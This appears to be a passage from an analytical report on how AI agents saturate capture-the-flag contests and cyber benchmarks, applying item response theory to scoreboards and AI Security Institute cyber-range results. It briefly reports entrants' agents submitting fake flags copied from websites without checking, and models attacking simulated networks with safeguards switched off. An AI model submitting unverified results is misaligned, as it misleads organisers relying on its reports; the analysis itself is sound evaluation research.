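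When the authors analysed all the properties together, age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. The authors suggest that developers keep tuning their systems against a fixed target until the differences between the systems disappear, but they note that their data can't confirm the cause.

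Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This follows partly from the index's formula, which includes the number of questions. At α = 0.5, a benchmark with sixteen times as many questions has twice the R for the same scores. The advice to use more questions still holds, because they make small differences easier to detect, provided the top systems get some of them wrong.

Several supposed safeguards made no clear difference. Benchmarks with multiple-choice answers were about as saturated as those with free-form answers, and questions built from templates did not differ significantly from varied ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Citation counts did not predict saturation after adjusting for age. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated at comparable ages, but this finding is also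 tentative because the age of a benchmark and the way it was written are hard to separate.

The study found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a benefit from secrecy. This is the result most relevant to CTFs, because organisers keep challenges hidden until the contest starts.

### Error in the score and error in the ability estimate

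The index and item response theory treat a top score very differently. In the index, the error comes from s(1 − s), which is largest at a score of 0.5 and falls to zero at full marks. If the first and fifth systems both score 100%, R becomes 0 ÷ 0. A tiny constant added to the denominator makes R zero and the index 1. This result is correct because the two systems are indistinguishable, but it depends on the added constant.

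Zero error is also too optimistic an estimate for a single perfect score. A system that answers 500 out of 500 questions correctly might still fail on one in 200 questions of the same kind. An exact calculation shows that a system with a true success rate of 0.05^(1/500), or 99.4%, would get a perfect score only 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably between 99.4% and 100%. That narrow range gives a buyer a precise estimate of how often the system will fail on such questions.

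The same result is much weaker evidence about ability. Suppose an entrant succeeds half the time on challenges of a certain difficulty, with the discrimination of 1.5 used for the twenty-challenge board above. Raising that success rate by 0.9 percentage points, to 50.9%, takes an increase in θ of about 0.02. The same 0.9-point rise from 99% to 99.9% takes an increase of about 1.5. A narrow range of scores near the maximum can therefore cover a wide range of ability.

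When every challenge has the same discrimination a, the two errors have an exact relation. The variance in the number of solves is the sum of P(1 − P) over the challenges, and the information is a² times that sum, so

standard error of ability = 1 ÷ (a × standard deviation of the number of solves)

Near the ceiling, as the error in an entrant's score shrinks, the error in the estimate of their ability must grow. This is why the strongest entrants' scores on the twenty-challenge board were steady even though the board measured their ability poorly.

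The error in the score matters when the goal is to estimate how often a system succeeds on tasks like these. A CTF ranking is meant to show who is more skilled, so the relevant error is the error in estimated ability, which is greatest among the top-ranked entrants.

### A security test that models solved on first use

AI systems now saturate security tests quickly. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes the finding in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, said its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater was describing his own company's product, but a government laboratory has since had a very similar experience.

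The UK's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. Unlike its earlier ranges, this one had no weak route planted for models to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

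Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs and its predecessor in all 11. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range, Zero Energy, to last much longer. The models exhausted it because they were stronger than its builders had planned for. Age and repeated tuning can't explain the result, since the range was new and its design was not a familiar target.

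Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of this result. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than intended. The institute also can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. The test therefore doesn't show that a model could do the same to a real company with a security team defending it, but it does show that the range can no longer separate the two Astra models by whether they succeed.

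The two models still differ in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. CTF platforms use the same kind of tie-break, but a CTF team has only one finishing time, which might depend heavily on luck, while this comparison uses about a dozen runs per model.

### Running a test again

Evaluators can run a model a dozen times from the same state, with no memory of earlier attempts, whereas a human team can meet a challenge for the first time only once. Repeated runs reduce random error but don't remove a ceiling. Twelve successes in twelve runs show, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate on Zero Energy is at least 78%. Another hundred successes would only raise that lower bound.

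Evaluators need new tasks to get past the ceiling, and they again have an advantage because they can give those tasks to both old and new models. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws. OpenAI therefore rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and the score fell to 39%. CTF organisers also write new challenges for every event, but last year's teams have since learned, changed members or bought better AI models. A comparison between years therefore mixes changes in the entrants with changes in the challenges.

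Writing harder tasks in advance also depends on knowing what will be hard for a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results on FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware with four grades of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. The Elite grade leaves room to measure better models, but the model did better on Hard than on Medium. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose slightly over the first three grades, from 14% on Easy to 17% on Hard. A CTF organiser who sets points by guessing at difficulty may misjudge it just as badly when some entrants use AI.

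Another approach is to drop the fixed maximum. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), language models play a game in which seven players at a time persuade, bargain and vote one another out. A model's chance of winning is its skill divided by the combined skill of all the players, so a stronger newcomer can always overtake the leader. Over 999 games among 49 models, GPT-5.5 came first with an estimated skill of 5.64, against 3.10 for the runner-up. It won 68 of its 152 games, and its losses make it possible to estimate an upper limit on its skill. A model that won every game would have no such limit, which is the same problem a perfect score creates. Murphy adds that the game could still saturate if new models stopped improving. It also measures persuasion among AI players, a different skill from solving a fixed set of tasks.

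### Solved tasks and tied people

Saturation can be good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid and covers a clearly defined task, near-perfect scores from all the top systems mean that AI can do the task. A company that needs exactly that task done can then stop comparing scores and choose the cheapest system.

Organisers run a CTF to find out who is better, so a fifty-way tie doesn't support a similar conclusion about the contest's purpose. They already know the challenges are solvable, usually because they solved them while writing them. People who tie on twenty challenges will usually get different scores on harder ones.

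AI systems that tie also differ, as the running times on Zero Energy show. Anyone who needs to know the limit of a model's ability is in the same position as the CTF organiser. According to Thesis9, the institute called its own result "a floor, not a ceiling". Item response theory treats a perfect score the same way.

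## What scoreboards from 2021 to 2026 show

picoCTF is a good place to look for a ceiling that appeared over time, because one institute has run the contest and kept its logs throughout. CyLab has left the platform open all year since late 2020, and its study covers the six annual contests from 2021 to 2026. The latest drew 14,286 people in 2,978 teams, who solved challenges 116,127 times in ten days. About 30% of them were middle or high school students, competing alongside university students and independent learners.

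### Six years of picoCTF

CyLab focuses on the teams ranked 6th to 50th, which solve most of the challenges every year. The contest's hard challenges are meant to separate these teams.

| Year | Length | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th | Leading teams that finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14 days | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 14 days | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
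| 2023 | 14 days | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 14 days | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 10 days | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 10 days | 100% | 0 | 18% |

The 2022 gap is not comparable with the others because that contest had a larger set of challenges.

The change at the top came abruptly in 2026. In 2025, these teams solved a smaller share of the hard challenges than in 2024, possibly because the contest was shorter. The gap between 1st and 50th place stayed the same, though CyLab sees early signs of compression that year. Contest length can't explain the jump in 2026, because the 2025 and 2026 contests both ran for ten days.

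A few teams had reached the maximum score in earlier years. If the last column refers to the top fifty, two teams solved every challenge within a day in 2023, and three did so in 2024. In each year those teams tied on full marks, at least 1,500 points ahead of the 50th team. In 2026 the tie extended to at least 50th place, where CyLab's comparison stops.

First solves also came much faster. For each hard challenge, CyLab measured the time from the start of the contest to the first solve. The median was between 40 and 340 minutes in the five earlier contests and 5 minutes in 2026. The mean fell from 309 minutes in 2021 to 29 in 2026, but it was still well above the median because a few challenges took much longer than the rest. Since these figures cover only the fastest team on each challenge, a handful of teams with good agents could have produced them, and they don't show how long a typical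 team needed.

The results for weaker entrants are better evidence of a broad change. Across the field, the solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7% to more than 18%. Between 20% and 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge in 2021, 2023 and 2024, compared with nearly half in 2026. Half of the American middle and high school teams solved at least one, up from about a fifth the year before.

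### The case that AI was the cause

CyLab could not see what players ran on their own computers, so its case that AI was responsible rests largely on ruling out easier challenges, leaked flags and a stronger field.

The organisers state that the 2026 challenges were about as hard as earlier ones. They know their own challenges well, but nobody can confirm this from the scores. If an entrant's chance on a hard challenge rises from 6% to 18%, with the discrimination of 1.5 used earlier, either the entrant's ability has risen by about 0.8 or the challenge is about 0.8 easier. Testers normally tell these explanations apart by giving both groups of test-takers some of the same items, but a contest with new challenges every year has no shared items.

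CyLab adds that the 2026 challenges used types of flaws that once took days for anyone to solve. This can be true of only some earlier challenges, because at least half of each year's hard ones were solved within six hours. Running the same fixed AI model on the 2025 and 2026 boards would be a firmer test. If it did no better on the 2026 board, the challenges probably had not become easier.

The argument against leaks is stronger. When solutions leaked in the past, weaker teams submitted them late and in clusters. In 2026 the fast solves began as soon as the contest opened, on new challenges, and the strongest teams all reached full marks. To produce that pattern, a leak would have had to happen before the opening, cover every challenge and reach fifty teams unnoticed.

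CyLab's argument doesn't rule out the third explanation, that the field became more talented. Newcomers did much better, while returning players improved their relative standing less often. CyLab argues that a more talented field would have improved across the board, but an influx of strong newcomers would produce the same pattern, because each newcomer who finishes above a returning player lowers that player's percentile.

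The field may also have shrunk. Anthropic, which entered Claude in the 2025 contest, counted 10,460 teams, of which 6,533 solved at least one challenge. CyLab counted 2,978 teams in 2026. The two counts may follow different rules, but if many casual teams had stayed away, the solve rate would have risen without anyone improving. For example, if 6% of 6,533 teams solved a challenge, the same teams would make up 13% of a field of 2,978. But a smaller field would not explain the tie at the top, because with fewer teams competing, the 50th team should have been weaker.

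There is also direct evidence of AI use. In March 2025, Claude solved 32 of picoCTF's 41 challenges and came 297th, even though a researcher spent part of the contest copying challenges into a chat window by hand. A model could therefore solve 78% of a picoCTF board a year before the fifty-way tie. In 2026, CyLab's logs recorded automated scans and wrong flags arriving faster than a person could submit them. Some players, including some who were contesting a disqualification, wrote in to say that their agents had copied fake flags from websites and submitted them without checking.

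AI is the most likely main cause of the change in 2026, because the change was sudden and came soon after agents improved. We know from the logs that some entrants used agents, but we can't tell from them how many of the top fifty did, or how much of the change was due to AI.

### Returning players and a moving comparison group

CyLab also followed people who competed again on the same account. Among 800 who played in 2021 and returned in 2022, 84% improved their score percentile, the share of the field they beat. Among 3,824 whose second contest came after 2023, only 41% did. The margin of error on the 43-point difference is about 3 points either way, so chance does not explain it.

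CyLab attributes part of the difference to a ceiling effect, reasoning that players must improve more to keep their rank when everyone else is improving. That describes a changing comparison group, which is a different problem. Suppose abilities in a field are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A player with an ability of 1 beats 84% of the field. If the player improves to 1.5 by the next year but the field's mean rises to 0.8, the player beats only 76%. The player's percentile falls despite the improvement, and this would happen even on a test with no maximum score.

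The remedies also differ. Harder challenges would separate the fifty teams with full marks, but they would not help a mid-table player whose rivals had improved. That player needs a fixed standard, such as the number of comparable challenges solved each year. Most returning players probably scored far below the maximum, since more than four fifths of the field failed the average hard challenge.

The earlier group is also a doubtful baseline. All 800 returned in 2022, when picoCTF had an expanded beginner track. CyLab excludes that year from its comparison of newcomers, because the track raised their results, but uses it as the end point for returning players. If the track also attracted more beginners, returning players would have found it easier to rise in the rankings. The 84% improvement rate may therefore be unusually high.

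CyLab's second explanation, that players who relied on AI improved their scores without improving their skill, is a well-founded concern but does not explain why percentiles stalled. These players should score higher as long as AI is available, whatever happens to their skill, and their percentiles would fall only if other players gained more. CyLab also found that the later group improved less on hard challenges. A changing comparison group might not explain that result, but the finding uses the same doubtful baseline.

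### Hack The Box's contests for companies

Hack The Box runs a yearly contest for corporate security teams, now called the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026. The top fifteen teams in 2026 therefore could not be ranked against one another by score. The company warns that the size of the board and the mix of challenges changed over the three years, so the increase may not come entirely from stronger teams.

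Solves also came earlier. The median solve was 1,564 minutes into the contest in 2024, 978 minutes in 2025 and 827 minutes in 2026. About four fifths of the drop came between 2024 and 2025, when the number of full completions barely changed. Between 2025 and 2026, completions rose fivefold but the median fell much less. As Help Net Security points out, the data can't separate the effects of AI from those of preparation, the choice of challenges and who took part.

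In 2026, teams could give an AI agent its own account. There were 93 such accounts, 46 of them active, and together they earned 4.6% of the points. This share may understate AI use, because a person can submit a flag that AI found. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had an agent account, compared with 16 of the 75 teams ranked below them in the top hundred. Agents may have helped those teams rank higher, or the best teams may have been the quickest to adopt them. Hack The Box accepts that the figures don't prove agents improved performance.

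Hack The Box made a more direct comparison at its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, which had 36 challenges over 72 hours. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 958 human-only teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Three of the challenges were not solved by any AI-assisted team.

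This is good evidence that the board was not too easy for that month's AI systems. It is weaker evidence that the best people were better than the best AI-assisted teams, because the top human team came from a group eight times as large. If both groups had the same normal distribution of ability, the best of 958 teams would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 120 about 2.6.

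Further down the scoreboard, AI-assisted teams did much better than human-only teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI-assisted teams solved an average of 27% of the challenges and human-only teams solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7. The company's headline ratio for all active teams is 3.2. Part of the difference between these ratios comes from teams that solved nothing, which made up 54% of the human-only group and 27% of the AI-assisted group. Including them raises the ratio from 1.7 to about 2.7.

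The rest probably comes from how the company averages. It takes the mean of the ratios for each challenge, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly any human-only team solved. If 2% of human-only teams and 8% of AI-assisted teams solve one challenge, and 40% and 60% solve another, the ratios are 4 and 1.5 and their mean is 2.75, but the AI-assisted teams' average solve rate is only 1.6 times that of the human-only teams.

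By the same measure, the AI-assisted teams' advantage was 3.2 among all teams but only 1.69 among the top 5% of each group. It was 2.40 on the easiest challenges, 3.89 on the medium ones and 2.97 on the hardest. The company interprets this as a limit on what AI can do, and recommends that employers keep their best people and train the rest to work with agents. It sells training for both. Teams with more interest or experience in AI may also have been more likely to enter the AI group.

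### Early places and final places

Alias Robotics, a Spanish company, entered CAI, the security agent it sells, in five contests in 2025. Its paper, *Cybersecurity AI*, concludes that Jeopardy contests are a solved game for a well-built agent. The paper is a vendor's account of its own product, and it often emphasises CAI's highest place during a contest over its final place.

The clearest case is a 48-hour contest on industrial control systems run by the security firm Dragos. The paper repeatedly says CAI ranked first there, but CAI led during hours 7 and 8 and finished sixth. Although the company paused it after 24 hours, it had already stopped gaining points by about hour 20, with two of the 34 challenges unsolved. At least one human team later solved one of those two, and no team solved the other.

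The claim that CAI was 37% faster than elite human teams also depends on comparing it with the average speed at which the top five human teams reached 10,000 points. One of those five took more than 20 hours. CAI reached that score in nearly five and a half hours, only about ten minutes before the fastest human team.

CAI won first place and $50,000 at NeuroGrid, but only among the AI teams. The paper reports that CAI reached 10,517 points in 64 minutes, and states in its discussion that human teams took more than 24 hours. But according to its account of the contest, the competitor that needed 24 hours was another AI team, so the comparison doesn't support the paper's claim of a twentyfold advantage over people.

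Other AI entrants also did better early in a contest than at the end. Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025. At Airbnb's invitation-only contest for technology companies, Claude was in fourth place after the first hour, with 13 of the 30 challenges solved, but it solved only two more over the next two days.

At Codegate 2026, a Jeopardy final held in Seoul in July, an agent from the South Korean university KAIST competed without human help against 20 teams. It was in 18th place after one hour and 7th after four, according to 김 (2026) in the ZDNet Korea article *"KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*. 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that it finished 18th.

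| Contest | AI entrant | Place during the contest | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box AI vs Human, 2025 | CAI | 6th (first 3 hours) | 21st of 163 |
| Cyber Apocalypse 2025 | CAI | 22nd (3 hours) | 859th of 8,129 |
| Airbnb, 2025 | Claude | 4th (1 hour) | 39th of about 180 |
| Dragos 2025 | CAI | 1st (hours 7–8) | 6th of more than 1,200 |
| Pointer Overflow 2025 | CAI | 14th | 21st of 635 |
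| Codegate 2026 | KAIST's agent | 7th (4 hours) | 18th of 21 |

These falls had different causes. Alias Robotics stopped CAI after three hours in the first two contests, so other teams had much longer to overtake it. CAI also joined Pointer Overflow on day 51 of 64. Claude kept working at Airbnb's contest but ran out of challenges it could solve.

Early rankings can also mislead because teams may delay submitting flags. An organiser at Codegate told 김 that many teams had solved challenges but were holding back the flags while they checked them. Half an hour into the contest, the champions of the previous two years were 17th. Codegate also used dynamic scoring, which reduced the value of early points from easy challenges.

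The KAIST agent, an autonomous system, could not keep up with most of the finalists, but this was not a contest against unaided people. 유 reports that combining several AI models helped decide who won, so the teams that finished ahead of the agent may have used AI heavily, with people directing it.

### Where the best entrants tie and where they don't

The clearest ceilings are in contests where several entrants reach full marks. Besides picoCTF and the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, this happened at Pointer Overflow, where the top three teams all scored the maximum 16,000 points. Ties just below the maximum are harder to interpret. For example, at AI vs Human, an event Hack The Box held with Palisade in March 2025, five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges. All eight failed the same challenge, which only about 14% of the human teams solved.

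Claude was one of the five. It started 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving house, so it lost places on the speed tie-break and came 30th overall and fourth among the AI teams. Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams if it had started on time.

The Dragos contest had a similar problem near the top. Among CAI and the five human teams that finished above it, three had 19,900 points and three had 18,900. No team solved every challenge, so this clustering is closer to stagnation than to a ceiling.

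Fluid Attacks' *CTF Edition 2026-2* reports the results of an individual contest held in July 2026 with 267 active players and 22 challenges. The top four players all scored 2,735 points. The tie would indicate a ceiling only if 2,735 was the maximum possible score. The organisers published a separate ranking for people who competed without AI.

The 2026 DEF CON final in August had no such tie. Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the winning team, Blue Water, gives the top three scores as 578,103, 454,797 and 425,686. Blue Water finished 27% ahead of the runner-up. The final used the attack/defence format, so teams could keep earning points for as long as the contest ran. The wide gaps show that the scoring still separated the teams, but not whether skill, team size or AI caused them.

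DEF CON's qualifier was a Jeopardy contest hard enough to leave strong teams with unsolved challenges. The joint Brazilian team that came 28th solved 20 challenges, under a rule that allowed AI as long as people led the work. CloudLabs UFSCar writes that the team made good progress on one challenge, a recording of radio signals, and then ran out of ideas. The team had AI agents try many of the remaining ways to decode the signals, but they found nothing. A solver from another team explained the trick afterwards.

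Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) explains why a ranking can stay meaningful even when AI solves some of the challenges. Under dynamic scoring, challenges that many teams solve with AI lose most of their value, so the ones AI can't solve decide the winner. In the earlier 500-point example, a challenge with only two solves would still be worth its full value. The ranking stays meaningful only while such challenges remain. In April 2026, when the article was published, AI could not solve most challenges on its own at DEF CON or at hxp, another hard contest. However, it had reportedly solved hxp's cryptography challenges the previous December.

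These contests differ in how far down the scoreboard the ceiling reaches:

| Contest | Result | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| picoCTF 2026 | Top 50 teams on full marks | Down to 50th place or further |
| Global Cyber Skills Benchmark 2026 | 15 teams cleared the board | Among the top 15 |
| Pointer Overflow 2025 | 3 teams on the maximum | Among the top 3 |
| Fluid Attacks, July 2026 | 4 people on the same score | Possible |
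| AI vs Human 2025 | 5 of 8 AI teams on 19 of 20 | Close to one for the AI teams |
| Dragos 2025 | 6 leading teams on two scores, board not cleared | None, but scores bunched |
| NeuroGrid 2025 | Best human team 36 of 36, best AI-assisted team 32 | None for the AI-assisted teams |
| Codegate 2026 | KAIST's agent 18th of 21 | None for the agent |
| DEF CON final 2026 | Top three far apart | None |

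In 2026, ceiling effects extended furthest down the scoreboard in a student contest and a corporate-team contest, while the hardest events still separated their entrants. The evidence from the hardest events may soon be out of date, because the DEF CON final took place in August and the 2025 results come from much weaker models than the two that solved Zero Energy.

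## Human and AI entrants on one scoreboard

AI can appear on a scoreboard in three ways. An autonomous AI entrant competes under its own name with little or no human help, as KAIST's agent did at Codegate. Some AI-assisted human teams declare that they use AI. Others don't, and their rows look like any other human team's. People who complain that AI has ruined the rankings often don't distinguish these cases, although undeclared help damages a ranking of people far more than a labelled agent does.

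### Autonomous entrants under fixed and dynamic scoring

If every challenge has a fixed value, an AI entrant's solves don't change anyone else's score, so removing the AI entrants from the scoreboard leaves the human teams in the order they would have had without them. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) lists seven agents that competed at AI vs Human, five of which placed between 20th and 34th. With the agents removed, a human team in 40th place would move up to 35th, with the same human teams above and below it.

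If AI agents fill the top ten rows of a scoreboard but the human teams below them have clearly different scores, the scoreboard still separates the human teams. AI dominance alone therefore does not make a scoreboard saturated or invalid. The human ranking has a ceiling only when human teams themselves reach the maximum score.

The labels need not be perfect for this purpose. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), an account of CAI's entry in the Dragos contest, attributes the agent's slow first hour to short challenges that needed manual intervention. That makes CAI's row weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, but it doesn't affect a ranking of the human teams, which excludes the row anyway.

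Removing AI agents from CTFtime's world ranking also requires recalculating the human teams' ratings, because the formula uses a team's place and the winner's points. Suppose two agents each score 5,000 and the best human team scores 4,000. The human team, in third place, gets 0.8 + 1/3, or about 1.13, times the event's weight. Without the agents, it would have got twice the weight.

Under dynamic scoring, deleting the AI rows may not restore the human order. Suppose one player has solved a hard challenge worth 490 points, and another has solved two medium ones worth 250 each. The second player leads by 500 to 490. A group of AI entrants then solves both medium challenges, which lowers the value of each challenge to 100. The second player now has 200 points and the first still has 490, so the first player leads, even after the organisers delete the AI rows.

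Organisers who know which accounts belong to AI can repair this by recalculating the points from human solves alone, but they can't undo the choices people made during the contest. Players use point values and solve counts to decide what to attempt next, and some may give up. A cryptography player at national-team level told Macaulay and colleagues that it was very demotivating to find that everything already had dozens of solves.

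### Teams that use AI

Removing an AI-assisted team from the scoreboard also removes its human members' results, so organisers need another way to interpret its score. Declarations of AI use help a little. At the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 54 teams had designated agent accounts, which according to Help Net Security made up 2.7% of registered accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags. But an account name shows only who submitted a flag, and the submitter may not have done the work.

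The DEF CON qualifier let teams describe themselves as no-AI, low-AI or human-led, and some organisers go further and run separate divisions. Labels like these allow comparisons within a category, but they don't show how much of a team's score depended on AI.

Unless teams declare their AI use, organisers don't know which rows of the scoreboard to compare. Macaulay and colleagues conclude that timing data can't yet distinguish AI-assisted play from fast, skilled human play, and that security players are unusually well equipped to disguise their timing. One online event allowed limited AI use but prohibited solving challenges entirely with AI. Its organisers banned about a hundred teams afterwards, using several kinds of evidence, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

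### How AI help hides a person's ability

A simple model shows what undeclared help does to a score. Let P be the chance that a person solves a challenge alone, and q the chance that the AI solves it alone. If the team gets the flag whenever either of them succeeds, it fails only when both fail, so

chance of a solve = 1 − (1 − P)(1 − q)

The chance of a solve is q + (1 − q)P, where q is the AI's chance of solving the challenge and P is the person's. The person's ability affects only P, so its effect on the chance of a solve is multiplied by (1 − q). If the AI solves the challenge 90% of the time, a rise in human ability has a tenth of the effect it would have without the AI.

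Item response theory already uses this formula for multiple-choice tests, where q is the chance of guessing correctly. Flags are hard to guess, so q used to be close to zero in CTFs. An AI that can solve most of the board makes q high for every entrant, regardless of their own skill.

For a challenge with a discrimination of 1.5, which the person would solve half the time alone, the information about the person falls quickly:

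| AI's chance of solving it (q) | Team's chance of a solve | Information about the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

On the earlier board of twenty challenges, an unaided person of average ability (θ = 0) is expected to solve 9.30, and a much stronger one (θ = 2) 17.15. If both use an AI with q = 0.9 on every challenge, their expected scores rise to 18.93 and 19.72, and the gap shrinks from nearly eight challenges to less than one. The standard error of the stronger person's ability estimate rises from 0.50 to 1.89, almost as large as the two-point difference in ability between them.

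With AI, clearing the board also stops being rare. The average person does it about 33% of the time, up from less than 0.1% without AI. An unaided person at θ = 3 does it 36% of the time. If nobody declares AI use, readers of the scoreboard can hardly tell these two people apart.

The formula assumes that the person's success and the AI's are independent, given the person's ability and the challenge. If the same obscure clues defeat both, they will tend to fail together, and each will add less to the team. In the extreme case, the person never solves a challenge that the AI misses, so the person adds nothing and the team's chance stays at 0.9. If they fail on different kinds of challenges, they do better together than the formula predicts.

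The formula also leaves out cooperation. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, the developers of the best autonomous agent let a person help it with the five challenges it had failed. Together, the agent and the person solved two, which raised the score from 4,900 to 5,700 and would have been enough for first place. On one of these, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a graphical program on a machine without a display. The person told it to read the code instead, supplied a password list that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look further. The agent and the person might never have found that flag working separately.

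### When skilled people get more from the same AI

So far q has been the same for everyone. If skilled people get more out of the same AI, q rises with θ, and the score regains some information about the person. In the last row of the table, for example, if q rises by 0.1 for each unit of ability, the information increases from 0.03 to 0.16, which is still less than a third of what the challenge provided without AI.

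There is some evidence for such a link. The university contest in the same study gave 41 participants an AI assistant and recorded how they used it. On a difficult hardware challenge, one team added its own technical observations and got much further than any autonomous agent. On a coding challenge, the same team pasted in only the description and did no better than the agents. An expert reviewed only a handful of cases, including these two, but both involve the same team, so a general difference between teams can't explain the contrast.

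However, the skill that raises q may be skill with AI rather than security skill. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27% for those with less. Among people who rated their security knowledge as low but had a lot of AI experience, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Of the three people who rated their security knowledge as high but had little AI experience, two solved one challenge or none.

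The groups were small, and the study measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, which partly measures CTF practice. Even so, the results suggest that at least two abilities affect an assisted score. A single θ can't represent both unless they rise and fall together.

### Equal ability and unequal chances

Psychometrics has a name for the condition that AI help breaks. A test has measurement invariance when people of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give a definition from Meredith (1993), which in this section's notation is

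F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

Here X is the set of results, g is the group and F is the distribution of results. Entrants of equal ability should have the same distribution of results whichever group they belong to. The groups' averages can still differ. If AI-assisted teams contain better players, they will score higher even on an invariant test.

Whether AI help violates the condition depends on the construct θ represents. If θ is unaided skill, AI help violates it, because two equally skilled people have very different chances of success when only one has an AI. If θ is what a team can do with any tool it can get, the AI is part of the team's ability, and the contest may be right to record the team's higher score.

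Differential item functioning is the same failure in a single item, where people of equal ability have different chances of solving it because they belong to different groups. Comparing total scores won't reveal it. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on testing for it, shows that two groups can differ significantly in total score even when no item is biased. Under the either-may-solve formula, AI adds q(1 − P) to the chance of a solve, so the distortion is largest for the weakest people.

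The usual test matches people on ability, using total score as a proxy. Analysts sort people into bands by total score, then compare how often the two groups in each band solved a particular item. The item passes if people with the same total do equally well on it regardless of group.

This fails when AI has raised the total score as well. On the twenty-challenge board, an average person with AI has nearly the same expected total as an unaided person at θ = 3, so the analysis would treat them as equals:

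| Chance of solving each challenge | Average person, no AI | Average person with AI | Unaided person at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 easy | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 8 moderate | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 4 hard | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Expected solves | 9.30 | 18.93 | 19.07 |

The correct comparison, between the two average people, shows that AI helped on every challenge. The matched comparison is between the person with AI and the person at θ = 3, and in it the person with AI does better on the hard challenges but worse on the other sixteen. From the matched comparison, an analyst would conclude that most of the challenges were biased against AI users.

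To avoid this, testers need to know who used AI, and they need a measure of ability that AI can't affect, such as results from a supervised round without AI. Ordinary contest logs provide neither. They record which account solved which challenge and when. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that many validity problems are visible only in results for individual items. That is true of CTFs too, but those results are not enough without a record of who used AI.

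Autonomous entrants raise a further difficulty because there may be no common ability on which to match them with people. Sühr and colleagues argue that a test designed and calibrated for people doesn't automatically measure the same trait in a language model. They usually check this by fitting one statistical model to both groups and comparing how strongly each item depends on the underlying trait. If those relations differ, the same score means something different for a person than for a language model.

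Petrov and Volkov found that the best agent at Cyber Apocalypse finished ahead of about 90% of human teams. We don't need a theory of ability to accept this as a statement about points in that contest. But it is evidence that the agent has more security skill than those teams only if scores reflect skill in the same way for AI and human entrants. Nobody has established this property, which is called measurement invariance.

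### Whether people and AI find the same challenges hard

A single difficulty scale might be a reasonable approximation if the same challenges were hard for people and AI. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) measures difficulty for machines by treating a pool of models as a class of students and counting their correct answers. It uses the term "curse of knowledge" for a possible mismatch in which questions that are hard for people are trivial for models.

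The university contest allows the same comparison for a CTF, because people and agents attempted the same 17 new challenges. Judging by the solve rates, there were 43 human teams. The 12 agents combined four agent programs with three Claude models. The rank correlation between human and agent solve rates across the challenges is 0.87, or 0.79 without the three challenges that nobody solved. The correlation may be high partly because many of the human teams were using the same Claude models.

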